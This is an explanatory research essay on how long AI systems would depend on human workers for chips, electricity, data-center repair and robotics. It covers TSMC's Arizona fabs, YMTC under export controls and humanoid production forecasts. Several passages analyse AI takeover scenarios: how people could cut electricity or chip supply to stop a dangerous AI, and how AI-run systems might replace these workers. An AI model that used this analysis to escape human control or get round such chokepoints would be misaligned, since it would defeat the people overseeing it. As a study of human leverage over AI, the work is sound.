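Modern fabs have already automated nearly all the carrying of wafers. Vehicles on ceiling rails move them between machines in sealed boxes of 25, and software decides where each box goes next. Robot arms inside the machines lift the wafers out. People shed particles that can contaminate the wafers, and a full box is too heavy for someone to carry all day.

Much of the routine control is automatic too. Sensors measure the wafers after a step, and software adjusts the settings for the next batch. Machine-learning programs sort pictures of defects and estimate when parts will fail. Engineers can watch hundreds of machines from an office, and if nothing goes wrong overnight, a production area may run for hours with hardly anyone in it.

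Claims about unstaffed fabs usually refer to this kind of operation. Samsung and SK hynix have set 2030 as their target for fabs that AI largely runs, but people could still be needed to repair the machines in those fabs. Maintenance robots are at an early stage. In December 2024 Lam Research introduced Dextro, a robotic arm on a cart that helps service the company's etching tools. Lam said the arm presses one replacement part into place more than twice as accurately as a person can. A technician still has to wheel the cart to the machine and set up the job.

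No manufacturer publishes a count of the tasks people still do. Cotra listed "How physically automated is TSMC right now?" among the questions a research project could answer. Company headcounts are only a rough guide to automation. TSMC's grew from about 57,000 at the end of 2020 to about 84,000 at the end of 2024, so its overall need for staff rose despite any automation. But those totals include researchers and office workers, and TSMC was building new fabs during that time.

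Cotra and Lee disagreed in their debate about how much anyone would gain from automating the remaining work in chip fabs. Lee guessed that fabs had already automated most routine tasks and kept their remaining staff because machines sometimes need fixing at night by someone with very particular knowledge. He said replacing them would save some salaries, but he was unsure it would make a fab much faster. Cotra replied that the profit would come from building more fabs, because TSMC was not expanding fast enough to meet the demand for AI chips.

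The shortage she described has continued. At a ceremony in Arizona in December 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, joked to customers that he had no wafers left to share, and the head of the chip designer AMD asked him for more in her speech. Cotra doubts that regulation, company culture or physical bottlenecks would delay automation in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once machines can do the work. She adds that AI companies could take over parts of the supply chain that move too slowly. Elon Musk's planned Terafab chip complex may be an example, though the Korea Times reported that TSMC was discussing subleasing part of it, so even it might rely on TSMC's people.

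The incentive to automate is therefore strong, but it is strongest for installing and repairing equipment, which machines do worst. A shortage of wafers makes it valuable to do this work faster, but the work involves reaching into cramped equipment and noticing when something feels or sounds wrong. Machines are well suited to carrying wafers, but little of that work is left to automate.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

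Tacit knowledge is practical skill that workers have not written down, sometimes because it is hard to put into words. For example, a fab technician might know that one machine gives bad results after cleaning unless it first processes twenty dummy wafers. AI Impacts argues that much of the knowledge in the chip supply chain is tacit, that engineers pass it on through apprenticeship, and that other organizations have found it difficult to copy.

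Lee considered how long the rest of humanity would take to restart the fabs if every employee in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. Lee thought it "quite possible that would take decades", because thousands of people in Taiwan each know something very specific, such as which settings a certain machine needs to avoid a certain problem.

In this scenario, the people who build scanners, mix the light-sensitive coatings and grow silicon crystals would be gone along with the fab workers, so the newcomers would have nobody to call and no fresh supplies. They would still have the recipes stored in the machines, the maintenance records and a stock of spare parts. From the recipes and records they could learn what settings their predecessors used, but often not why, which they would need to know as soon as a material or a part changed. Lee's "decades" is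 an intuition, and he said he did not know enough about the industry to have a strong view. Still, the difficulty is real, because a working machine and a manual are not enough to produce chips at a profit, or even at all.

Cotra had two replies. The first is that AI systems would already have the knowledge from their training. Automating a Taiwanese engineer's work would be profitable, so she expects companies to teach AI systems to do it through reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for successful attempts. The second is that AI systems might become so good at learning that they could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

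The first reply holds better for some jobs than for others. Fabs record huge amounts of data about temperatures, pressures and defects, which an AI system could learn from, and a model that suggested better settings would quickly pay for itself. Fabs record much less about what a technician's hands do inside a machine. Companies could collect that data with cameras and pressure-sensing gloves, but only while the experts were still at work.

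The second reply is limited by how long chips take to make, which has little to do with intelligence. An engineer can test a single step within hours or days, but some faults show up only when a whole chip is finished. If making a chip takes three months, ten rounds of trial and error, each building on the last, take two and a half years. An AI system could learn more from each round and test many variations at once, which might cut the number of rounds considerably, but it could not make the wafers finish much sooner.

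Others have suggested that AI systems could avoid EUV scanners by drawing circuits directly with a beam of electrons, as mask makers already do. This would be far slower and need many more machines for the same output, so no company does it for ordinary production. It might be good enough for a system that prioritized survival over cost, but someone or something would still have to make the wafers, the chemicals and the electron-beam machines.

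### What happened in Arizona

TSMC's move to Arizona is a partial test of the two positions. The company announced the project in 2020, began construction in 2021 and planned to start production in late 2024. The first fab was to make a generation of chips that TSMC already made in Taiwan, and the company could send its own experts to Arizona.

In July 2023 TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, complained of "an insufficient amount of skilled workers" with the expertise to build a chip factory. He said the company might have to fly in technicians from Taiwan to train U.S. staff. Fortune (2023) reported that production would probably slip to 2025. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to Send More Taiwanese Workers to U.S* described a plan to send more than 500 skilled workers to help install equipment.

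Despite the delay, the Arizona fab had a 4 percent better yield than comparable plants in Taiwan, Rick Cassidy, the president of TSMC's US business, said in October 2024 (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC Arizona fab delivers 4% more yield than comparable facilities in Taiwan*). Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona*, which reproduces the company's timeline, dates volume production to the last quarter of 2024. The first equipment had arrived about two years earlier, in late 2022. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reported that the fab was contributing to TSMC's profits by July 2026.

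The second fab may go faster. Its machines were to start arriving in the fourth quarter of 2026, and TSMC aims for volume production in the third quarter of 2027, less than a year later. If TSMC meets that schedule, it will suggest that the first fab started slowly more because TSMC was new to the country than because such work always takes that long.

TSMC moved the knowledge mainly by moving people. TrendForce's *TSMC Flags Four Key Challenges in Arizona Buildout* (2026) cites a report that more than 1,000 Taiwanese engineers on three-year assignments in Arizona were nearing the end of their contracts. Sohail's *TSMC Arizona is sending engineers to Taiwan* describes groups of Arizona engineers going to Taiwan to learn the next two generations of chipmaking. This supports Lee's view that important knowledge stays with experienced workers. It also suggests that what Cotra's first reply describes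 has yet to happen, because in 2026 TSMC was still sending engineers abroad even though it had strong reasons to store its expertise in software.

The yield figure is evidence against Lee's argument. People without the experience of TSMC's Taiwanese staff learned to run an advanced fab within a few years and, by one measure, did better than their teachers. Some of the knowledge may also be quick to teach. In 2026 TSMC and Arizona State University launched a course that they expect to prepare equipment technicians "in weeks or months rather than years", according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC, ASU launch tech training program to meet workforce demand*.

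The Arizona project had teachers, so it cannot show what would happen without them, which is the situation Lee described. The early delay is also weaker evidence about tacit knowledge than it seems. Liu was talking about building and equipping a fab, and TrendForce lists water supply, complex regulation and visa delays among the project's other problems. A shortage of pipefitters or permits can delay a fab even when its staff know how to make the chips.

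### When American engineers left Chinese fabs

Something closer to what Lee described happened in China, where the people with the expertise left and did not intend to train replacements. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) issued export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China. From October 12, "U.S. persons" needed a license to service equipment or otherwise support the production of advanced chips in China, even if the equipment had no American content. The bureau said it would normally refuse licenses but would consider applications case by case for fabs whose owners were based in the US or certain allied countries.

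Toolmakers acted at once. The China Project's *Your phones and cars aren't going to work the same* (2022) reported that American companies had pulled support staff from virtually all the Chinese fabs they served. One of the most affected was Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's leading maker of flash memory, which stores data in phones and solid-state drives. Asia Business Daily's *Due to Biden's Export Controls... US Semiconductor Equipment Companies Begin Halting Support* reported that toolmakers stopped supporting the machines already in YMTC's fab and suspended installing new ones. TrendForce reported that Simon Yang stepped down as YMTC's chief executive on the eve of the controls, and that several American employees who had helped develop its production process resigned afterward.

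YMTC kept producing after the rule, though some observers had expected a collapse. IDTechEx's *The Impact of Newly Added US Sanctions on the Chinese Semiconductor Sector* called it "unachievable" to make advanced logic chips, the kind that do calculations, without advanced equipment, software and help from the suppliers' experienced engineers. Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC* reported that YMTC had tried to buy all the equipment and spare parts it could in the weeks before the rule. Its own engineers then took over work that the toolmakers had done.

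Tom's Hardware's *China's premier memory-maker YMTC struggles amid chokehold of US sanctions* describes damage that appeared slowly. YMTC's share of the world market rose from under 1 percent in 2020 to more than 5 percent by 2023, then fell back below 5 percent in the second quarter of 2025. Toolmakers no longer serviced the fab, so research engineers had to adjust the production machines, which made each new design slower to introduce. The equipment was also aging. Yet YMTC had started making its fifth generation of memory and was working on a sixth.

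Chinese toolmakers gradually filled part of the gap. By September 2024 they were handling more of YMTC's main production steps, though the company still relied on key machines from ASML and Lam (TechNode, 2024). TechInsights, which takes chips apart to study them, examined a YMTC chip that it suspected was made partly on Chinese machines, and thought the company had simplified the design to cope with poor yields. Tom's Hardware's *YMTC's third Wuhan fab clears Beijing's 50% local tooling threshold* describes a stronger recovery, with more than half the equipment in YMTC's third fab coming from Chinese suppliers. The company expected to start the fab in late 2026, and at full capacity it would raise YMTC's output by half, but it still depends on imported lithography scanners.

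YMTC therefore kept its existing fabs running while it spent about four years preparing a major expansion that relied less on foreign help. Logic chips followed a similar course. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes AI processors for Huawei on older lithography machines. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites industry estimates that only about 40 percent of the chips made this way work, against the usual 80 percent, and that SMIC may not be able to shrink its circuits any further. The method is expensive, but IDTechEx was wrong to call such chips unachievable.

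The episode shows less about withheld expertise than it first appears to, for four reasons.

- The United States also restricted sales of new machines, so nobody can separate the effect of missing engineers from the effect of missing equipment. The analysts whom Tom's Hardware cites put YMTC's falling market share down mainly to the equipment.
- The personnel rule was partial. ASML's memo, which eeNews Europe quotes, applied to its US employees, including foreign nationals who lived in the US. Staff from other countries could continue to serve some Chinese customers.
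- Thousands of experienced Chinese engineers stayed at work, and China already had toolmakers and a government willing to pay for more.
- People took over from people. A robot that had never opened an etching chamber would start from much further back.

The ban on new equipment makes the loss of expertise look more damaging to YMTC than it was. But for the other three reasons, withdrawing everyone from an AI-run fab could do far more harm, and take much longer to overcome, than anything YMTC went through.

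A US bill called the MATCH Act might be a better test. It would end ASML's servicing of machines already in China, including maintenance, software updates and spare parts, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). More than 300 of the older scanners are thought to be running there. Critics expect Chinese companies to take the machines apart and copy them. A lithography specialist who writes under the name Lithos Graphein told the Hindustan Times that a Chinese company would probably hire ASML's local staff. Those workers would then supply the expertise that the US government had ordered ASML to withhold. Withholding know-how works only if the workers take part or have nowhere else to use it.

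### Why withholding chips acts slowly

If everyone who makes chips stopped work today, AI-run systems would probably need more than a decade to replace them, though this is a rough judgment. With skilled workers and heavy state support, Chinese suppliers raised their share of China's market for chipmaking tools from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, but they still have no EUV scanner in production. AI systems would also need robots that can do the technicians' work. If Cotra is right about how quickly companies will automate, the time needed will be much shorter in the 2030s.

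Chipmaking is probably the part of AI production that would take longest to replace. But if it stopped, about half of today's servers would still work six years later, as long as people kept maintaining the buildings.

A halt would affect growth much sooner. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips would otherwise double every year, and that 12 percent of the installed chips fail annually. If new deliveries stopped, the stock after t years would be the following fraction of what it would have been:

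e^(−0.12t) / 2^t

This comes to 44 percent after one year, 20 percent after two and 9 percent after three. People trying to stop an AI system from multiplying could achieve a lot within two years, unless better software let it run many more copies on the same chips. People trying to shut down an AI system that was already dangerous would have to wait most of a decade, but cutting its electricity would work far sooner.

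The delay also depends on where in the chain people stop work. If quartz or wafer suppliers stopped, existing stocks could keep chip production going for months. Scanners would keep running after ASML's engineers left, until too many had developed faults that the fab's technicians could not fix. Packaging has the smallest buffer, so a walkout there could cut deliveries of finished AI chips within weeks.

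People could hold out more easily without new chips than without electricity. Phones, cars and hospital equipment contain chips that last for years, so most households could do without new ones for some time. Many car parts and appliances use older types of chip from other fabs, which could stay open. Companies that sell AI chips and phones would lose money from the first month, and so would the workers who had stopped making them.

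## Robots that could replace human hands

Repairs, electricity and chips all require people to do manual work at some point, such as reseating a cable, pushing coal onto a conveyor or cleaning an etching chamber. Robots that could do general manual work would therefore shorten the time needed to replace human labor for every input at once.

A robot's body consists of motors, joints, grippers or fingers, sensors and a battery. Its controller is software that turns sensor readings into movements. Cotra and Lee disagreed about which of the two keeps today's humanoid robots from being useful. Cotra leaned toward poor control, while Lee put more weight on the body. The answer affects how much warning people would get, because companies could install a better controller on thousands of existing robots within days, but a better body would have to be designed, tested and mass-produced.

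### What robots can do without an operator

Most factory robots repeat motions that an engineer programmed, such as welding the same joint on every car. General-purpose robot models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot's arms. Developers train them on many hours of robot recordings, often made while people steered the arms, and then usually add examples of the particular task.

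*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, reviews the evidence on 14 tasks. The table gives some of its findings on handling objects.

| Task | Where robots did it | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Commercial use | Over 99 percent, according to roboticists |
| Plugging connectors into battery packs | Factories of the battery maker CATL | 99 percent, according to CATL |
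| Folding towels for laundries | Commercial use | 99 percent passed a quality check |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | One-hour demonstration | 95 percent, according to the maker |
| Folding jeans | Laboratory | 75 percent |
| A set of hard chores, such as opening a lock with a key | Laboratory | About 52 percent on average |
| Assembling furniture | Laboratory | Robot positions planks, a person drives the screws |
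| Connecting the cables inside a PC case | Nobody has tried the whole task | None |

Companies reported several of these figures about their own products, so only the broad pattern is reliable. Robots do well where the owner can arrange the workplace around them and the objects vary little. Of the tasks listed, cabling the inside of a PC is the closest to repairing a server. Robots had plugged cables into the outside of computers, where a camera can see the ports and an arm can reach them, but both are harder inside a cramped case. Robots were also typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, though they can partly make up for this by working 20 hours a day.

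Rivière and Denain identify transfer as the main bottleneck. By this they mean a robot's ability to cope with objects and places that were missing from its training. *Robot Generalization Beyond Volume* (2026) expresses the problem as a formula:

G = p_seen × G_seen + p_unseen × G_unseen

A robot's overall success rate, G, is the average of its success rates in familiar and unfamiliar situations, G_seen and G_unseen, weighted by the share of each kind of situation, p_seen and p_unseen. Suppose a robot succeeds 99 percent of the time in familiar situations and 30 percent of the time in unfamiliar ones. In a warehouse where 2 percent of situations are unfamiliar, it succeeds about 98 percent of the time. On a repair round where 40 percent are unfamiliar, it succeeds only 71 percent of the time. According to the paper, most benchmarks report success in familiar situations, although success outside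 the laboratory depends mainly on unfamiliar ones. Recording the same few situations thousands more times would not help much, because rare situations add up to a large share of the total.

*X2Real* (2026) ran four general-purpose models through tabletop tasks in simulation, and all four did worse when conditions differed from their training. The developers' own model fell from 53.9 to 34.3 percent. In *MESA* (2026), three models trained on real robots completed fewer than 2 percent of the subtasks in a simulator they had never encountered. According to the paper, success rates this low cannot show how the models would rank against each other or perform on real robots.

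Practice can narrow the gap between how well robots handle familiar and unfamiliar situations. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) tested a real robot that had to pick a carrot off a moving conveyor and put it on a plate. After ordinary training, it succeeded in 24 of 25 familiar trials but only 8 of 25 unfamiliar ones. Practice through reinforcement learning raised the second figure to 17 of 25. The robot still failed about a third of the unfamiliar trials, a rate that would be too high for a data center technician.

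### Language models that steer robot arms

In September 2026 researchers found that a general AI model could control simulated robot arms with some success, without any training on robots. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. At each turn the model received three camera images and gave a target position for a gripper, and ordinary software worked out the joint movements. Astra succeeded in 22.5 percent of trials. The best of the 40 robot models on the benchmark's public ranking reached 19.3 percent, and OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 reached 0.9 percent with the same setup as Astra.

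Astra was much better at understanding tasks than at performing delicate ones. It succeeded in 31 percent of the open-ended tasks, such as picking out an object from a description, compared with 2 percent for the top-ranked robot model. On tasks that needed precision, it succeeded 4 percent of the time, while one robot model reached 20 percent. It never inserted tubes into a rack successfully, which the best robot model did 59 percent of the time. The comparison somewhat favors Astra, because it received a written description of each task and the robot models did not. When Zhang and colleagues moved to real robots, they had to stop because Astra repeatedly issued unsafe movement commands, some of which damaged the equipment.

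Researchers at the robot company Galbot found a similar split in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026). On ten simple simulated tasks, mostly picking things up and putting them down, Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 trials, while π0.5, a leading robot model, succeeded in 18. On harder two-armed tasks, Astra alone succeeded in 26 percent of trials. That rose to 48 percent when it reviewed movements proposed by π0.5 and corrected them where necessary, though π0.5 still supplied 86 percent of the movements. With simulated human-like hands, Astra alone scored 17 out of 100, compared with 44 for π0.5 and 62 for the two together.

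Astra was also slow. In one walking test, 30 seconds of movement took 250 calls to the model at about 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours, with the simulator paused during the calls. GPT-6.1 Sol, the model *MESA* tested, was faster but still took a median of 13 times as long as the simulated robot's movements. A controller this slow could replace a failed server overnight, since nothing moves while it computes, but it could not catch a slipping part or steer a bulldozer on a coal heap.

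These results partly support Cotra. The jump from 0.9 to 22.5 percent came from a better general model, with no change to the robot, and on simple tasks a general model can now beat one built for robots. But understanding a task was easier than carrying it out. The remaining failures mostly involved contact, force and timing, for which Lee and others think robots' bodies are inadequate.

### Are the bodies good enough?

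Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that hardware does not hold robots back. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. They have also built structures underwater with remote-controlled submersibles and performed surgery through robotic instruments. In each case a machine did skilled work because a skilled person controlled it. Companies used this method only where a person could not be present, since otherwise it made more sense for the person to do the job directly. If AI could control the machines, companies would no longer have that reason to limit their use.

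Binder also thinks robots don't need hands as good as a human's. Amputees have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable. Workshops need dexterity today because people designed them for hands, but an owner could mount a tool directly on a robot's arm.

Binder's examples are strongest as evidence that motors and joints are precise and powerful enough, and weaker as evidence about sensing. A split hook has no feeling at its tips, but the wearer can feel the cable pull on the shoulder, and the operator of a remote manipulator has a lifetime of experience with how objects behave. Most remote work is also done in settings that engineers prepared for it, with special tools and plenty of time.

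The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues the opposite in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, about 1,000 of them at each fingertip. Brooks describes two videos from a Swedish laboratory that show how much these receptors matter. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, after researchers have numbed her fingertips, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long.

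Brooks adds that decades of work on jointed robot fingers have not produced any that are strong, sturdy and long-lasting enough for industry. Factories mostly use grippers with two parallel jaws or suction cups. He also thinks companies are collecting the wrong data. Figure and Tesla planned to train humanoids largely on video of people working, which records where the fingers went but not what they felt or how hard they pressed. Speech recognition could learn from recordings because telephone engineers had already worked out how to capture sound, and nobody has an equivalent for touch. He put the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity more than ten years away.

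Brooks has a commercial interest, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids. His forecast may also be too pessimistic. If CATL's claim about its battery factories is accurate, humanoids were plugging in connectors at human speed within months of his post. The match test is weaker support for him than it first appears, because the woman with numb fingertips did light the match, and after a walkout slow work would still be better than none.

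Binder and Brooks are also partly talking about different robots. Brooks disputes the idea that a humanoid could step into any human job as it is now done, and he expects successful robots to look quite different from people. Binder expects owners to redesign the work. Both could be right, but the difference affects how much leverage people would have. If people walked out, AI systems would be left with data centers, power plants and fabs built for human hands. Redesigning them would take years, so in the near term, the time needed to replace people depends mostly on how well robots can work in existing facilities.

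### Batteries, wear and the sidewalk robots

Lee worries more about energy, reliability and repair than about touch. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. A human body can work for decades in a wide range of conditions and heal injuries such as a cut finger. Rivière and Denain also found endurance to be a large constraint. The best four-legged robots operate for about two hours, while wheeled ones last 10 to 20 hours but struggle on rough ground.

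Wear is a harder problem than batteries, at least indoors, where a robot can swap its batteries or plug itself in. Lee gives the example of a robot that must go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow grinds down. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. That assumes the robot works as fast as a person. At 20 hours a day, it would take five months at a third of human speed and about 16 months at a tenth, and a robot like Lee's would probably need its elbow repaired several times before then.

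Lee also pointed to a robot whose hardware worked. In 2020 he visited George Mason University in Virginia, where wheeled robots from the company Starship delivered lunch along the sidewalks at four miles an hour. He wrote that such robots seemed about to appear everywhere. Six years later Starship was much bigger, but the robots were still not everywhere. Lee could not say exactly why, but he suspected a mixture of the engineering needed to make them more reliable, the human labor needed to maintain them, and thin profits.

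The lunch delivery example shows that a working robot can take many years to spread, but it is close to a worst case. A company that saves a few dollars per trip has little reason to hurry, whereas a fab that cannot find enough technicians would pay a great deal for a robot that could do their work. The example is a better guide to the maintenance robots need than to how fast a rich industry would adopt them. Lee accepted that cheap, reliable humanoids with poor hands could do most tasks if owners fitted machines with bigger knobs, and said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids would change his mind.

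### How fast factories could build robots

Even an AI that could control robots perfectly would need robots to control. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates world output of five types of robot in 2025. It then considers a scenario in which robots suddenly become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, making demand nearly unlimited. The last column shows the paper's estimate of the yearly rate production could reach by the end of 2030.

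| Robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Yearly rate by end of 2030 after the shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million clearly achievable, 5–10 million plausible |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million clearly achievable, 8–15 million as a central estimate |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million achievable, 300–500 million ambitious |
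| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years | No separate estimate |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | No separate estimate |

Denain and Rivière call the six-month doubling for humanoids anomalous. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. In addition, most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, because the robots can do little useful work, so current sales are weak evidence of demand from employers. They think the ten-month doubling of four-legged robots is a better guide, because companies buy those robots for inspection and security.

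Growing from 16,000 humanoids a year in 2025 to 10 million is a 625-fold increase, or about 9.3 doublings. If output doubles every six months, it reaches 10 million after 4.6 years, in early 2030. If it doubles every year, that takes 9.3 years, until late 2034.

Manufacturers have announced targets that would require production to double at least every six months. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reported that Tesla planned to build 5,000 humanoids in 2025 and at least 50,000 in 2026, and that Figure saw a path to 100,000 by 2029. Agility Robotics had a factory in Oregon that could supposedly build more than 10,000 a year, but Denain and Rivière put its actual output at roughly 150 to 500. If production kept doubling every six months through 2026, the world would make about 64,000 humanoids that year, and Tesla's target alone would account for most of them. If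 production doubled yearly, the total would be 32,000. A full count for 2026 should show which estimate is closer when it appears in 2027.

The fast trend would soon run into a shortage of precision reducers, the gearboxes between a motor and a joint that trade speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. Planetary reducers carry the load in joints such as the thighs, and the world makes about 3 million a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids at six each. Cycloidal reducers, common in elbows, lead to the same limit, with 2 million made a year and four needed per robot. Both limits assume that every reducer goes into a humanoid, although other machines need them too. Humanoid output would reach 500,000 a year after five doublings, which would be early 2028 if it doubles every six months.

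Other parts would allow higher output. Torque sensors would limit it to about 1.25 million humanoids a year and servo motors to about 4.5 million, while the supply of cameras is practically unlimited. More dexterous hands would worsen the reducer shortage and could reduce the number of robots built. Tesla's latest Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other makers copied that design, each humanoid might need at least three times as many reducers.

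Reducers are still far easier to make than chips, because they need micrometer rather than nanometer precision and no clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a shock. With a shock, they think output could grow 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

Factories also take time to build. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in 8 months. With unlimited money, similar plants in China might take 6 to 9 months, though 10 to 12 is more usual. In most Western countries they take at least two years, but a company could convert an existing American car plant in 6 to 10 months. To double output every 6 months, companies would have to start building the next factory before the last one had opened.

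Denain and Rivière also looked at past emergencies. American fighter production grew 1.25-fold a year before the country's wartime mobilization and 2.8-fold a year during it. Synthetic rubber took four years to go from almost nothing to a large industry, even with government money. In the most comparable cases, growth sped up by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. If humanoid output reached 200,000 a year by the end of 2027 and its growth then sped up by a similar factor, it would be 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. Their own estimates are lower because building factories and expanding reducer supply would take up much of 2028. To get from 200,000 to 10 million in three years, output would have to double about every six and a half months, which is nearly the pace they call anomalous.

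A robot that works 140 hours a week puts in 3.5 times the hours of a full-time worker. If it is 3 to 10 times slower than a person, it does the work of about 0.35 to 1.2 full-time workers. If each robot lasted five years, making 10 million robots a year would maintain a fleet of 50 million, equal to roughly 17 to 58 million workers. That is in the range of Cotra's guess that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI. At 3 million a year, the fleet would do the work of 5 to 18 million. These figures depend on the five-year life, which no humanoid has yet demonstrated in heavy use.

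### Robots that make and repair robots

In 1980 a NASA study group designed a factory for the Moon that would dig up lunar soil and build copies of itself, starting from about 100 tons of equipment. The group's report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, used the word "closure" for how completely such a factory could supply its own needs. The group expected Earth to keep sending some parts that were hard to make, such as electronics. For robots, closure is the share of their parts and repairs that they can supply themselves.

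The measure of closure depends on what one counts. Electronics might make up less than 1 percent of a humanoid's weight, so robots could make over 99 percent of a new robot by weight and still need a chip fab to finish it. A fab without people would in turn need robots, so neither can reach full closure alone.

Binder argues that automating 95 percent of work would, for a long time, be nearly as good for growth as automating all of it. If people must still do one task in 20, those freed from the other 19 can move to it, so production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers. More generally, automating a share c of the work lets the same workforce support 1/(1 − c) times the output.

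That holds only while people keep working. If they stop, and robots can fix a share c of their own breakdowns while the rest are permanent, a fraction cⁿ of the fleet still works after n breakdowns per robot. The table compares Lee's example of a robot that breaks down every week with a sturdier one that breaks down once a month.

| Share robots can do themselves | Growth possible with the same human workforce | Half the fleet lost without people, weekly breakdowns | Half the fleet lost without people, monthly breakdowns |
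|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 20-fold | 3 months | 1.1 years |
| 99 percent | 100-fold | 1.3 years | 5.7 years |
| 99.9 percent | 1,000-fold | 13 years | 58 years |

The model is crude because it leaves out two things: robots could strip dead machines for parts, which would slow the loss, and frames and wiring would wear out long before 58 years had passed. But it explains why the last few percent matter so much. While people were at work, an owner might barely notice the difference between 95 and 99.9 percent. If the people left, that difference would determine whether the fleet lasted months or years.

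Robot factories are nowhere near running without people. Agility plans to employ 500 people at its Oregon plant to build up to 10,000 robots a year, or one person for every 20 robots. With the same number of workers per unit of floor space, factories large enough to make 10 million robots a year would need nearly 800,000 people. Denain and Rivière expect large plants to be far more efficient and estimate 40,000 to 120,000 workers, plus about 40,000 to build the plants. None of these figures includes the people who make reducers, motors, batteries and chips. Once robots could do assembly work, makers could staff the plants with a small part of their own output, since even 120,000 workers is few compared with 10 million new robots a year.

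Denain and Rivière assume throughout that human engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion. If those people stopped work at the start, AI systems would have to begin with existing robots. Even if output doubled every six months, makers would have built fewer than 100,000 humanoids by the end of 2026, and few of those can do useful work. Most of the several million robotic arms in the world's factories are bolted to the floor.

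## Which human contribution would be needed longest

General-purpose robots would probably not replace technicians, power crews and fab staff at the same time. Fab staff have knowledge that is hard to copy, and miners and cable installers work in places that are hard for machines to reach. The table compares what would happen if people stopped supplying each input today. The durations are rough estimates.

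| Input | How long AI would keep running | Time to replace the workers | Where the workers are | What could replace them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-center repairs | Months until cooling or power equipment fails; about six years until half the servers do | 3 to 10 years | A crew at each site | Robots, in buildings designed for them |
| Electricity | Days to weeks while the grid lasts, then 1 to 3 days on diesel | 5 years or more | Spread over many plants and line crews, though a few operators can disconnect a site | Solar panels with batteries, and repair robots |
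| New chips | About six years until half the servers fail, though growth ends within weeks or months | More than 10 years | A few companies, some without competitors | Fabs run by AI systems that have learned the engineers' skills |
| Scattered manual work, such as mining and laying cable | Days to years, depending on stocks | Probably more than 10 years | Thinly spread over many countries | General-purpose robots |

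The figure for scattered work rests on a guess Lee made in his debate with Cotra. He thought it would take 10 to 20 years to go from the first robot with all the abilities of a person to at least 100 million such robots that are affordable and easy to repair.

Of today's workers, chipmakers and people who do scattered manual work would take longest to replace, so AI would depend on them longest. But withholding something hard to replace may not be effective. Without new chips, for example, existing servers would keep running for years. Withholding electricity would be most effective now, because data centers would stop within days and AI-run systems would need years to replace the power crews. A general strike at power plants would probably collapse first, since homes and hospitals would lose power too, but utility staff could disconnect only the data centers.

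That advantage might not last. A company that gave its data centers enough solar panels and batteries would no longer depend on the utility, even if it still bought every chip from TSMC.

### The case for chipmaking

Chipmaking has the longest chain of suppliers, and a few companies control many of its links. Globaia, which publishes an online atlas of the AI supply chain, maps 109 stages across 15 countries and counts 32 chokepoints, where one company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, a forum post on how AI might build an economy without people, calls chip factories the main difficulty.

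The post guesses that robots could build everything they need in about a year, but gives no calculation. The time it takes to open a mine is enough to make this doubtful. Exploration and feasibility studies typically take over a decade, planning and permits 1.8 years, and construction 2.6 years, according to a reader's comment on Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar on how fast robots could build more robots. An AI that had taken over a country could skip the permits and dig around the clock, but it would still have to find the ore.

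Replacing people in chipmaking would take a long time today because AI systems lack much of what engineers know and robots cannot do technicians' manual work. The shortage of AI chips gives companies a strong reason to close the knowledge gap while the engineers are still at work. If they succeed, the remaining work in a fab would be mostly manual maintenance, as in power plants and data centers, so chipmaking might not need people for much longer than those facilities would.

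### The last 1 percent

Lee expects AI to need people longest in jobs that machines do almost entirely. His examples include mining, logging, climbing telephone poles to replace fiber optic cable, and moving through crawl spaces to connect it. A robot might do 99 percent of such a job, but a person still has to be there to do the rest. He expects companies to keep dividing work this way for a long time, because a specialized robot bolted to the floor is cheaper and sturdier than a humanoid, and one worker can bring it parts and repair it.

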